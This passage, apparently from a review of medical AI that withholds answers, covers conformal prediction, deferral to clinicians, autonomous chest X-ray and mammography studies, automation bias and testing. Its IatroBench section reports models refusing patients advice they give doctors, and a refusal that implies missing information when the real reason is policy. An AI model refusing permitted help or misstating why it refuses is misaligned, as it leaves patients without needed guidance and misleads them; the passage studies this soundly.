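Here $f(x)_y$ is the model's probability of diagnosis $y$ for patient $x$, so a high score means the model did badly. The developer sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 calibration cases, that is the 90th score. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

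Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a patient is suddenly short of breath.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.21 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Collapsed lung | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The doctor sees two diagnoses, pneumonia and a clot. A stricter program could show a diagnosis only when the set contains exactly one, so it would abstain for this patient.

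If $C(x)$ is the set for a new patient and $y$ the true diagnosis, the guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 0.9$$

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

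The guaranteed probability is an average over possible sets of calibration cases and new patients. A particular hospital has only one calibration set, and with 99 cases the probability for its own patients could easily be 87% or 93%. More calibration cases narrow this range.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient or subgroup separately. Suppose nine in ten patients are adults, and the sets contain the correct answer 92% of the time for adults but only 72% of the time for children. The overall figure is still 90%. Developers can calibrate separately for adults and children, but they need enough cases in each group and have to choose the groups in advance.

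Showing only the sets with one diagnosis doesn't preserve the guarantee either. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have a one-diagnosis set and 80 of those sets are wrong, while 20 of the other 400 sets omit the true diagnosis. The sets contain the true diagnosis for 90% of all patients, as guaranteed, but 13% of the displayed diagnoses are wrong.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it doesn't cover a new scanner, or patients who lack a test that nearly all the calibration patients had. The prediction set also can't include a disease missing from the model's list, so it is always wrong for patients with such a disease.

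### Comparing the model with the clinician

The rules so far treat a clinician as a fixed cost, but clinicians also make mistakes, and not always on the cases that are hard for a model. Learned deferral takes this into account. The system passes case $x$ to a clinician when

$$r_{\text{model}}(x) > r_{\text{clinician}}(x) + c$$

where each $r$ is the expected error on cases like this one and $c$ is the cost of the clinician's time in the same units. Suppose $c$ is 2 percentage points. On a blurred scan, the model might be wrong 20% of the time and radiologists 25%, so deferring would add errors. For a rare fracture, the model might be wrong 5% of the time and radiologists 1%. The system should defer that case, although the model is much more confident about it than about the blurred scan.

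To train a system to defer to clinicians, developers need past cases that include both the true diagnosis and a clinician's answer. They can train a second model to predict whether the classifier or the clinician will be wrong, or add "defer" to the classifier's possible outputs and train the whole system together. In either case, the resulting rule depends on how accurate the clinicians in the data were, so a system trained on senior radiologists' answers may defer too often to a junior doctor.

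Learned deferral can also produce unsafe failures even when it works as designed. If a decisive test is missing, the model might be wrong 40% of the time and the doctor 45%. The rule then lets the model answer because its error rate is lower, without checking whether either has enough evidence. Ordering the test would be better than relying on either of them.

### Required inputs

A required-input check runs before the model and doesn't depend on any probability. Suppose a program suggests doses of intravenous potassium, which can stop the heart if the patient's level is already high. The rule can simply be to withhold the dose if there is no potassium result. The program should also check that the result belongs to this patient, has a plausible value and is recent. A low result from yesterday could lead to a dangerous dose if the patient has been on a potassium drip since then.

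This rule prevents the error that makes Chow's rule fail, because the program can't replace the missing result with a normal one. Doctors can understand the rule without knowing statistics, and hospital staff can test it by deleting a result. The message can also identify the missing value, which a confidence score doesn't do.

A hard requirement covers only the gaps that its designers anticipated. It may also block an answer that the missing value couldn't change. For scoring systems, comparing the lowest and highest possible totals avoids these unnecessary blocks. A potassium dose almost always depends on the result, so a hard requirement is fine there.

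For images, the nearest equivalent is a quality check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes tools that the AIX-COVNET Collaboration built from traditional and AI methods, with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

### Reporting only clearly normal chest X-rays

The largest clinical evaluations of selective answering come from radiology. In these evaluations, the AI reports only the images it judges clearly normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Coverage here is the share of images the AI clears, and the most serious error is clearing an abnormal one.

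The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a 2024 study of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. About 63% of their X-rays had a finding worth reporting. The published accuracy figures imply the following error-coverage curve.

| Abnormal X-rays caught | X-rays cleared | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 99.0% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 98.0% | 21% | 6.0% |

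Moving from the second setting to the third clears only another 3% of the X-rays, and nearly a quarter of those extra X-rays are abnormal. A hospital that looked only at the first column would see a drop of one percentage point.

The radiologists' own reports caught 87.2% of the abnormal X-rays. When the researchers set the AI to catch the same share, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Systems with equal error rates can therefore differ in how much harm they do, which is a good argument for assigning penalties to errors, as Chow's rule does.

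*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of this approach. The table uses its counts for five of them. The Danish study here is an earlier one.

| Setting | X-rays | Cleared by AI | Abnormal among those cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays that the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
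| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 29% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Indian healthcare sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |

The Indian system cleared a third of its abnormal X-rays. Its selective error is still only one abnormal X-ray per 1,000 cleared, because just 0.3% of its X-rays were abnormal. The Danish system misses the smallest share of disease but has the worst selective error, because 72% of its X-rays were abnormal. When a disease is rare, a buyer therefore needs to know the share of sick patients the system would send home, as well as its coverage and selective error.

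The studies do not support Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice. The reviewers rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias. The only large study run under real-world conditions was their own, in Moscow. It reports that the AI cleared 54.8% of X-rays with no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal ones. The absence of false alarms suggests that the study did not judge the AI against a fully independent reading. The review's average coverage of 42.3% is also too high, partly because the review lists the Danish study at 28% instead of 8.5%.

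A year-long trial in five British hospitals gives a more cautious estimate. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 63,083 X-rays without using its results for care. The system classified 20% of them as normal, and radiologists' reports disagreed with about 6% of those results. Some disagreements arose because software had misread the report. After excluding these, experts found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.25%, or one in 400, of the 12,422 X-rays classified as normal, which is the relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray no radiologist would read. Storey and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% because they divide by all the X-rays.

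British hospitals can't yet use such a system without a radiologist, because the law requires a human to sign off each report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) caution in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that studies define "normal" differently. Some count harmless changes due to age as normal and others don't, so the studies' coverage figures aren't directly comparable. They also caution that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out disease. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and an AI that receives only the image can't take those symptoms into account.

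### Sharing mammograms between AI and radiologists

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority are normal. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study, led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center, of an AI that makes a decision only when its certainty is high enough. The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht and tested them on the other half.

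For each mammogram, the AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty, the entropy of its average score for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

| Dutch study | Two radiologists for all | AI when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that AI decided alone | 0% | 38% |
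| Recalls per 1,000 women | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The uncertainty figure separated easy cases from hard ones, since the AI's AUROC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. In two published examples, the AI would have missed an invasive cancer on its own but flagged its result as uncertain, so radiologists would have seen the images. It was wrongly certain about one cancer that screening had found, an early form that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Even among the certain cases, the AI caught 85.4% of cancers, while the two radiologists caught 88.9%. A rule that compared only their errors might therefore have left more of these cases with the radiologists. The case for automation depends on the 38% reduction in reading work.

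This was a simulation on old examinations, some from 2003. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a related system in live use with 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no opinion on the rest. Radiologists still read every mammogram, and the software raised an alert if they were about to clear one it had tagged as highly suspicious.

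With AI support, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the two groups were not randomly assigned, although the researchers adjusted for this. Bunk co-founded Vara.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Screening in the AI-supported group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 tagged examinations, about one per 7,700 examinations.

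That figure may be too low. Where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged "normal" without showing them the tag, about one in 4,300. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, although the numbers are small and the groups differ in other ways. Neither count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

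Not reading the examinations tagged normal also saves less work than their share of the caseload suggests. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these examinations and 67 seconds on each of the others. In the AI-supported group, 59% of examinations were tagged normal, and leaving them unread would have saved about 46% of the reading time. Nash and colleagues expect a similar effect with chest X-rays, because the cases left for radiologists would be more complex and more tiring.

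In the best-tested approach, a human still reviews every case. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women in Sweden, in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Earlier analyses found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. The latest results cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include some that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial supports using AI to decide where a second reader is needed, but it didn't test leaving mammograms unread by a radiologist.

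European screening programmes can now let software report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara (2026) announced in September that its software had European certification for this use. *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, in The Next Web, points out that the company's main study, the German one, tested a different mode, in which radiologists read every mammogram.

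Vara's system also has a rule for withholding answers at a whole site. It monitors changes in mammography machines, recall rates and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. The rule could catch a problem that affects many women, such as a faulty software update. It is less useful for a single unusual patient, who would barely change a site's averages.

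Thresholds need this kind of monitoring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live data differed from the past data, and the researchers found the threshold needed recalibrating.

### Patients whose results the system withholds more often

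A system that uses a single threshold can withhold answers more often for some groups than for others. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about mammograms from younger women with dense breasts. Under the proposed rule, two radiologists would read these mammograms, as they do now, so these women would be no worse off unless the queue for human reading grew longer. Older women with less dense breasts would more often get a result that no radiologist had checked. According to RSNA, most women prefer to have at least one radiologist read their mammogram.

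Confident errors are more dangerous than other errors because they pass the threshold. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients from a small minority, and 15 of those errors have high confidence. If the threshold withholds half of the group's results, including the other five errors, 15 of the remaining 50 answers are wrong. The group's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, even if the rule lowers the error rate for patients overall.

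There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which chest X-ray systems caught fewer abnormalities in minority ethnic groups. If such a system issued "normal" reports automatically, there would be no radiologist to notice the abnormalities it missed. The British study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. That is reassuring about accuracy, but even if the AI is equally accurate overall for two groups, it can be certain more often for one of them, or wrong more often when it is certain. To check for such differences, hospitals would need figures for coverage, selective error and missed disease for each group separately.

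## What withholding an answer costs, and how people respond

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, such as 0.5 units for a doctor's time. That figure is realistic only if a doctor takes over promptly and decides as well as they would have without the software. If nobody takes over, the patient goes without advice, which can do more harm than an imperfect answer.

### What happens if nobody acts

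Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the potential harm of medical advice, including the harm of giving none. They started with 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or higher belongs in the patient's plan. An error can be recommending a dangerous action or leaving out a vital one, and it counts as potentially severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was.

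The 2026 revision of the paper covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Following their advice exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors caused omission harm, which is harm from leaving out an action or information the patient needed.

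The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems, so giving no answer is a poor default for these patients.

However, most of the omissions in the benchmark differ from abstentions. Suppose a model recommends three sensible blood tests and leaves out an urgent scan. The plan looks complete, so the doctor has no reason to look for anything missing. If the model had replied "I can't advise on this, ask a kidney specialist", it would have left out even more, but the doctor would have known that the question still needed an answer.

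How much harm an open abstention does depends on what happens next. Suppose a hospital withholds all of a system's answers, and a share $h$ of the patients get a specialist's advice in time. Assume that this advice never causes severe harm and that nobody does anything for the other patients. The rate of potential severe harm is then

$$(1-h) \times 37\%$$

For the worst system in the benchmark, withholding an answer is safer than giving one if more than about a third of the patients reach a specialist. For the best system, more than 92% have to reach one. If a system abstains only on the cases it handles worst, a smaller share could be enough, provided that inaction is no more dangerous in those cases than in the rest.

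The percentages are rough because the grading software often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues also added clarifying details to the cases, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how models behave when a decisive fact is missing.

### Refusals that look like caution

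A model can also withhold information because its training discourages giving it to patients. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for this on 60 clinical scenarios. Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 matched pairs, which present the same problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's request for advice.

In one pair, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, three times a day for three years. The psychiatrist who prescribed it has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the pills will run out in ten days. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for cutting down. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give one in all five graded replies, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the request came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all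 five times.

Gringras measured omission harm on a scale from 0 (a reply that gives the person a workable way forward) to 4 (a complete refusal to engage). The gap is the score for the patient's version minus the score for the doctor's, so a positive gap means the model left out more for the patient. Two language models scored the replies, and one of them was also being tested.

| Judge | Average gap, five models | Gap for Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap for Llama 4 |
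|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.38 | +0.65 | +0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.22 | +0.06 | +0.83 |

Both judges' scores showed an average gap, but they differed on which model accounted for it. Most of the gap in Gemini's scores comes from Llama 4, which also left out a lot in its answers to doctors and so may lack the knowledge. Scores from two other judges showed average gaps of +0.16 and +0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

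A checklist of actions provides more specific evidence. In eight of the pairs, when a doctor asked, models covered 82% of the actions likely to conflict with safety training, compared with 69% when a patient asked. They covered 73% of other actions for doctors and 71% for patients. A judge that was merely harsher on replies to patients should have lowered both kinds of score. But Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the checklist, and with only eight pairs the contrast could still be due to chance.

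The benchmark has other limits. Gringras wrote scenarios in which caution and helpfulness conflict, and kept only those that triggered caution in at least four models, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The two versions of each case differ in who is asking, but also in wording and in at least one clinical detail. A single author wrote all the scenarios and model answers. The results date from February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

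The alprazolam case shows how a policy refusal can be mistaken for caution about missing information. "Please see a prescriber" suggests that the model lacks information, but the patient had supplied the relevant facts, and the model could produce a schedule. The refusal may still have been right, because ten days is too short for a safe withdrawal according to the benchmark's own reference answer, and a psychiatrist can supervise the patient and prescribe more. An honest reply would have explained that the model does not give such schedules to unsupervised patients.

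Scoring rules can hide the difference too. Under the rules Gemini used, a reply that offers at least one practical way forward can't score above 1 for omission harm. Gemini and two physicians who applied the same rules all gave a zero to a refusal in the alprazolam case, because it pointed the patient to people who could prescribe. That score is defensible if the patient can reach one of them within ten days.

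A test that counts only dangerous statements would give a blank reply a perfect score. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 requests worded as coming from a doctor, but for none of the same requests worded as coming from a patient. Nearly all the blank replies had reached the output limit, probably because the model used it all on reasoning before writing any visible text.

### After an unreadable photograph

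Eye screening offers a long record of what happens to patients after a system rejects an input. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Some photographs are too dark or blurred to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system to grade such photographs. Many of the photographs were ungradable, and conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance and the nurses' work. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the AI graded about as accurately as retina specialists, but it too concluded that screening programmes must plan for local conditions and workflows.

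People whose retinal photographs are unreadable may still have retinal disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinal disease, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had unreadable photographs. Among those with a readable result, about one in seven had the disease. The people with unreadable photographs were older than the rest, averaging 72, so a programme that did nothing after an unreadable photograph would neglect its older patients most.

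*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in patients with unreadable retinal photographs than in other patients. It used the records of 799 patients in a programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had a full eye examination within a year of an unreadable photograph. Of these, 2.6% had the most advanced form of retinal disease and 2.9% had swelling at the centre of the retina. The sample excludes patients who never had the examination, and their eyes could be worse.

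A programme can refer every patient whose photograph is unreadable. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* reports that staff advised these patients to see a specialist, as if the photograph had shown severe disease, and a call centre tried up to three times to book the visit. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a project in northern India that sent such patients to the district hospital and phoned a month later to check whether they had gone. Without such a call, the programme can't tell which patients completed the referral.

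Referring everyone with an unreadable photograph takes up appointments, and a better photograph may make the referral unnecessary. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* counted unreadable photographs as positive results. On that basis, two doctors correctly cleared only 70% and 76% of healthy eyes. When patients received drops to widen their pupils before the photograph, the doctors cleared 89% and 92% and caught nearly as much disease as they did without the drops.

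*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, evaluated an AI system that prompts the operator to retake a poor photograph. Retaking a photograph is a quick and easy response to a rejection. But the system also grades every photograph, however poor. If an operator skips the retake and only the grade reaches the doctor, the result is an unsafe failure.

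People also answer without enough information. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, a Kenyan study, compared graders at different levels of training. A retina specialist judged 105 images ungradable. The first-level grader nevertheless graded 46 of them and classified 34 as free of disease. Handing an unreadable image to a person is therefore not enough unless that person can get a better image or examine the eye.

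### After an inconclusive heart tracing

Smartwatches that record a heart tracing also withhold results, and the message goes straight to the patient. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* pooled earlier studies and found that 15% of results were inconclusive overall, and 20% for the Apple Watch. Causes include poor recordings and heart rates above 150 or below 50 beats a minute, at which the Apple Watch doesn't classify the rhythm. Atrial fibrillation often makes the heart race, so the condition the watch is meant to detect can cause an inconclusive result.

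In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) followed people who had just had a procedure to stop atrial fibrillation. The researchers asked 85 of them to record an ECG on an Apple Watch every day and whenever they felt symptoms. When the watch gave an answer, experts agreed with 96% of its "atrial fibrillation" labels and 95% of its normal ones.

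The watch did not classify 342 of the first 1,093 tracings that patients sent in for review. Experts found atrial fibrillation in 52% of the unclassified tracings. Among the unclassified tracings labelled "high heart rate", 57% showed atrial fibrillation and another 6% showed a different fast rhythm. Patients chose which tracings to send and were less likely to send those labelled normal, so atrial fibrillation may be rarer among all unclassified tracings. Patients most wanted an answer for the tracings they had marked with symptoms, but the watch failed to classify 34% of these.

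Most patients tried again, making another recording on the same day for 88.6% of unclassified tracings. That is a good outcome for an abstention, since a repeat takes the patient a minute. But these trial participants had received instructions, and a buyer with no instructions might take "inconclusive" to mean "nothing found". Even in the trial, 28% of the patients never sent in a tracing, and the researchers allowed up to 72 hours for review.

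The rate of inconclusive results varies widely. In another group of patients after the same procedure, *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* found that only 185 of 3,604 tracings (5%) were inconclusive. Some abstentions are probably needless. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* tested a new algorithm and the software from four devices on the same 824 tracings. The device software classified 16% as inconclusive, compared with 1.2% for the new algorithm.

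Leaving out inconclusive results also makes a product look better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Single-Lead Electrocardiograms* discusses a study sponsored by Apple, in which the watch detected 98.3% of atrial fibrillation and correctly cleared 99.6% of people without it. Including the unclassified tracings lowers these figures to 90.5% and 85.2%. The higher figures measure how reliable the watch is when it gives an answer, while the lower ones measure how often a person gets a correct answer at all.

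### How doctors respond to wrong answers

Abstaining is most useful when doctors would otherwise follow the wrong answer, which automation bias and complacency make likely. In automation bias, doctors stop looking for evidence against a machine's output. Complacency is a more general reliance on a system, such as no longer checking on patients because an alarm has stayed silent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained both as problems of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

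In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. This judgement was closely linked to what they did next.

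| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 77% | 34% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 35% | 92% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions and doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, a citation is a poor substitute for abstention, since it can make an unfounded answer look well supported.

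Participants in other experiments deferred less to the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by the developers of an AI for lung tissue slides, reports 5,264 readings in a randomised trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. Pathologists adopted a harmful error from the AI in 12 readings, which is 10% of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all readings, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

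In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells on a slide was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of these and corrected a mistake in the other 29. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases in which the expert had been right and the AI gave wrong advice.

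Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarises *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given a version without them.

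*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such research, also concludes that wrong AI advice substantially lowers clinicians' performance. It adds that individual clinicians often can't tell which recommendations are wrong. How often they follow wrong advice probably depends heavily on the task, since a pathologist can check an AI's answer against the slide, while a doctor reading a written answer may have nothing to check it against.

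### Showing how sure the system is

A system can display a doubtful answer with a confidence figure instead of withholding it. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested this for breast cancer diagnosis, with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the displayed confidence was low, participants agreed with the AI less often and took longer to decide. When it was high, agreement did not rise significantly, but participants performed slightly worse. A low figure can therefore make people more careful, though this helps only if the AI is less reliable when its confidence is low.

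Another trial tested a warning signal from other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three different language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

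The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Half the recommendations contained errors, so the warning had more chances to help than it would with a more accurate system. The rating models, like the model they rate, can judge an answer only by the facts they receive.

### When the system tells doctors to decide

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that when the AI withholds an answer, the clinician decides as if the AI did not exist. The Dutch mammography study made a similar assumption about radiologists. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the general assumption with 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients.

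The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which is a sudden, dangerous difficulty in breathing. It has three common causes, each treated differently: pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and chronic lung disease with steroids. A patient can have several at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". This group still saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient.

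The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong and the few where it was right but the software still withheld it.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. For missed treatments, abstaining was no better than showing predictions that were nearly always wrong. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

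The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that "defers" did not mean the patient lacked the condition, but some may still have read it that way. Or the displayed predictions may have drawn their attention to the other causes. If the AI flags heart failure and gives no prediction for pneumonia, a doctor may settle on heart failure and not prescribe antibiotics.

The study has weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected how they compared with the later cases. The cases were written descriptions, and the confidence intervals are wide. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience may help. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the researchers did not design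 the study to compare these groups.

If the effect is real, it changes the calculation behind learned deferral, which compares the model's error rate with the clinician's. Suppose a model misses 35% of needed treatments in some group of cases, and clinicians working without AI miss 31%. Learned deferral would pass these cases to the clinicians. But if they miss 42% after reading "the model defers to you", the deferral adds errors. Developers should therefore measure how clinicians perform after a deferral, with the actual message on the screen.

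The wording may matter. "The model defers to you" gives no reason or next step. A message such as "Pneumonia not assessed: chest X-ray unreadable. Repeat?" would make it harder to mistake an abstention for a negative result. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a message, so whether it would prevent missed treatments is unknown.

### Whether a doctor's review is enough

Some people argue that a system doesn't need to abstain if a doctor reviews every answer. The average results partly support this. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected nearly five wrong answers for each correct answer they changed to a wrong one, and a system that abstained more often would have given them fewer answers to correct. Abstaining can also cause the problems described above, from wasted appointments to missed treatments.

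In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues tested how well 101 American generalist physicians use an AI's advice. Each physician wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. When they used the assistant, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

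The physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, if they had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans. These physicians' review therefore removed useful advice. The study doesn't show how many dangerous recommendations they caught. The questions were also ones that generalists would normally take to a specialist, so the physicians often lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake.

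Doctors reviewing an AI's plan are especially likely to miss omissions, because they can question a drug that the plan lists but must think of a missing test unprompted. They may also be slow to improve with experience, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. When a patient asks a chatbot at home, no doctor reviews the answer.

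The case for relying on doctors to review the software's answers is strongest when they form their own opinion first, can see the evidence themselves and have time to examine it. Pathologists reading lung slides come close to meeting these conditions. Without those conditions, doctors need the software to show which answers lack support.

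## How the behaviour is tested and what regulators require

A hospital can test how software behaves when information is missing by removing information it needs and recording what it does. An accuracy test on complete records can't show this.

### Removing one input at a time

The tester starts with past cases that have complete records and known answers, then makes altered copies. One copy of a chest-pain record might lack the troponin result. Others might have a result that is a week old, belongs to a different patient or has the wrong unit. For an image classifier, the tester can send a black image, a side view instead of a front view, or a scan from a machine the classifier hasn't been tested with. Changing one input at a time shows which change caused the response.

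The tester also needs to know which missing information matters. A tester can work this out for a scoring system by comparing the lowest and highest possible totals, but for an open-ended diagnosis clinicians have to judge, preferably before they see the software's answer. Copies of a case that lack only an unimportant value are useful controls, because the software should still answer them. The tester also needs the unaltered originals, because a system that often abstains on incomplete cases may abstain nearly as often on complete ones, as one Qwen model did in the MedAbstain tests.

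The altered records should reach the software through the hospital's usual data connection, because a program along the way may fill in a normal value before the model runs. For each case, the tester records whether the system

- answers as usual,
- answers with a warning that names the gap,
- asks for the missing item,
- defers to a clinician, or
- stops without a message.

Language models need several runs per case, since the same question can get different replies.

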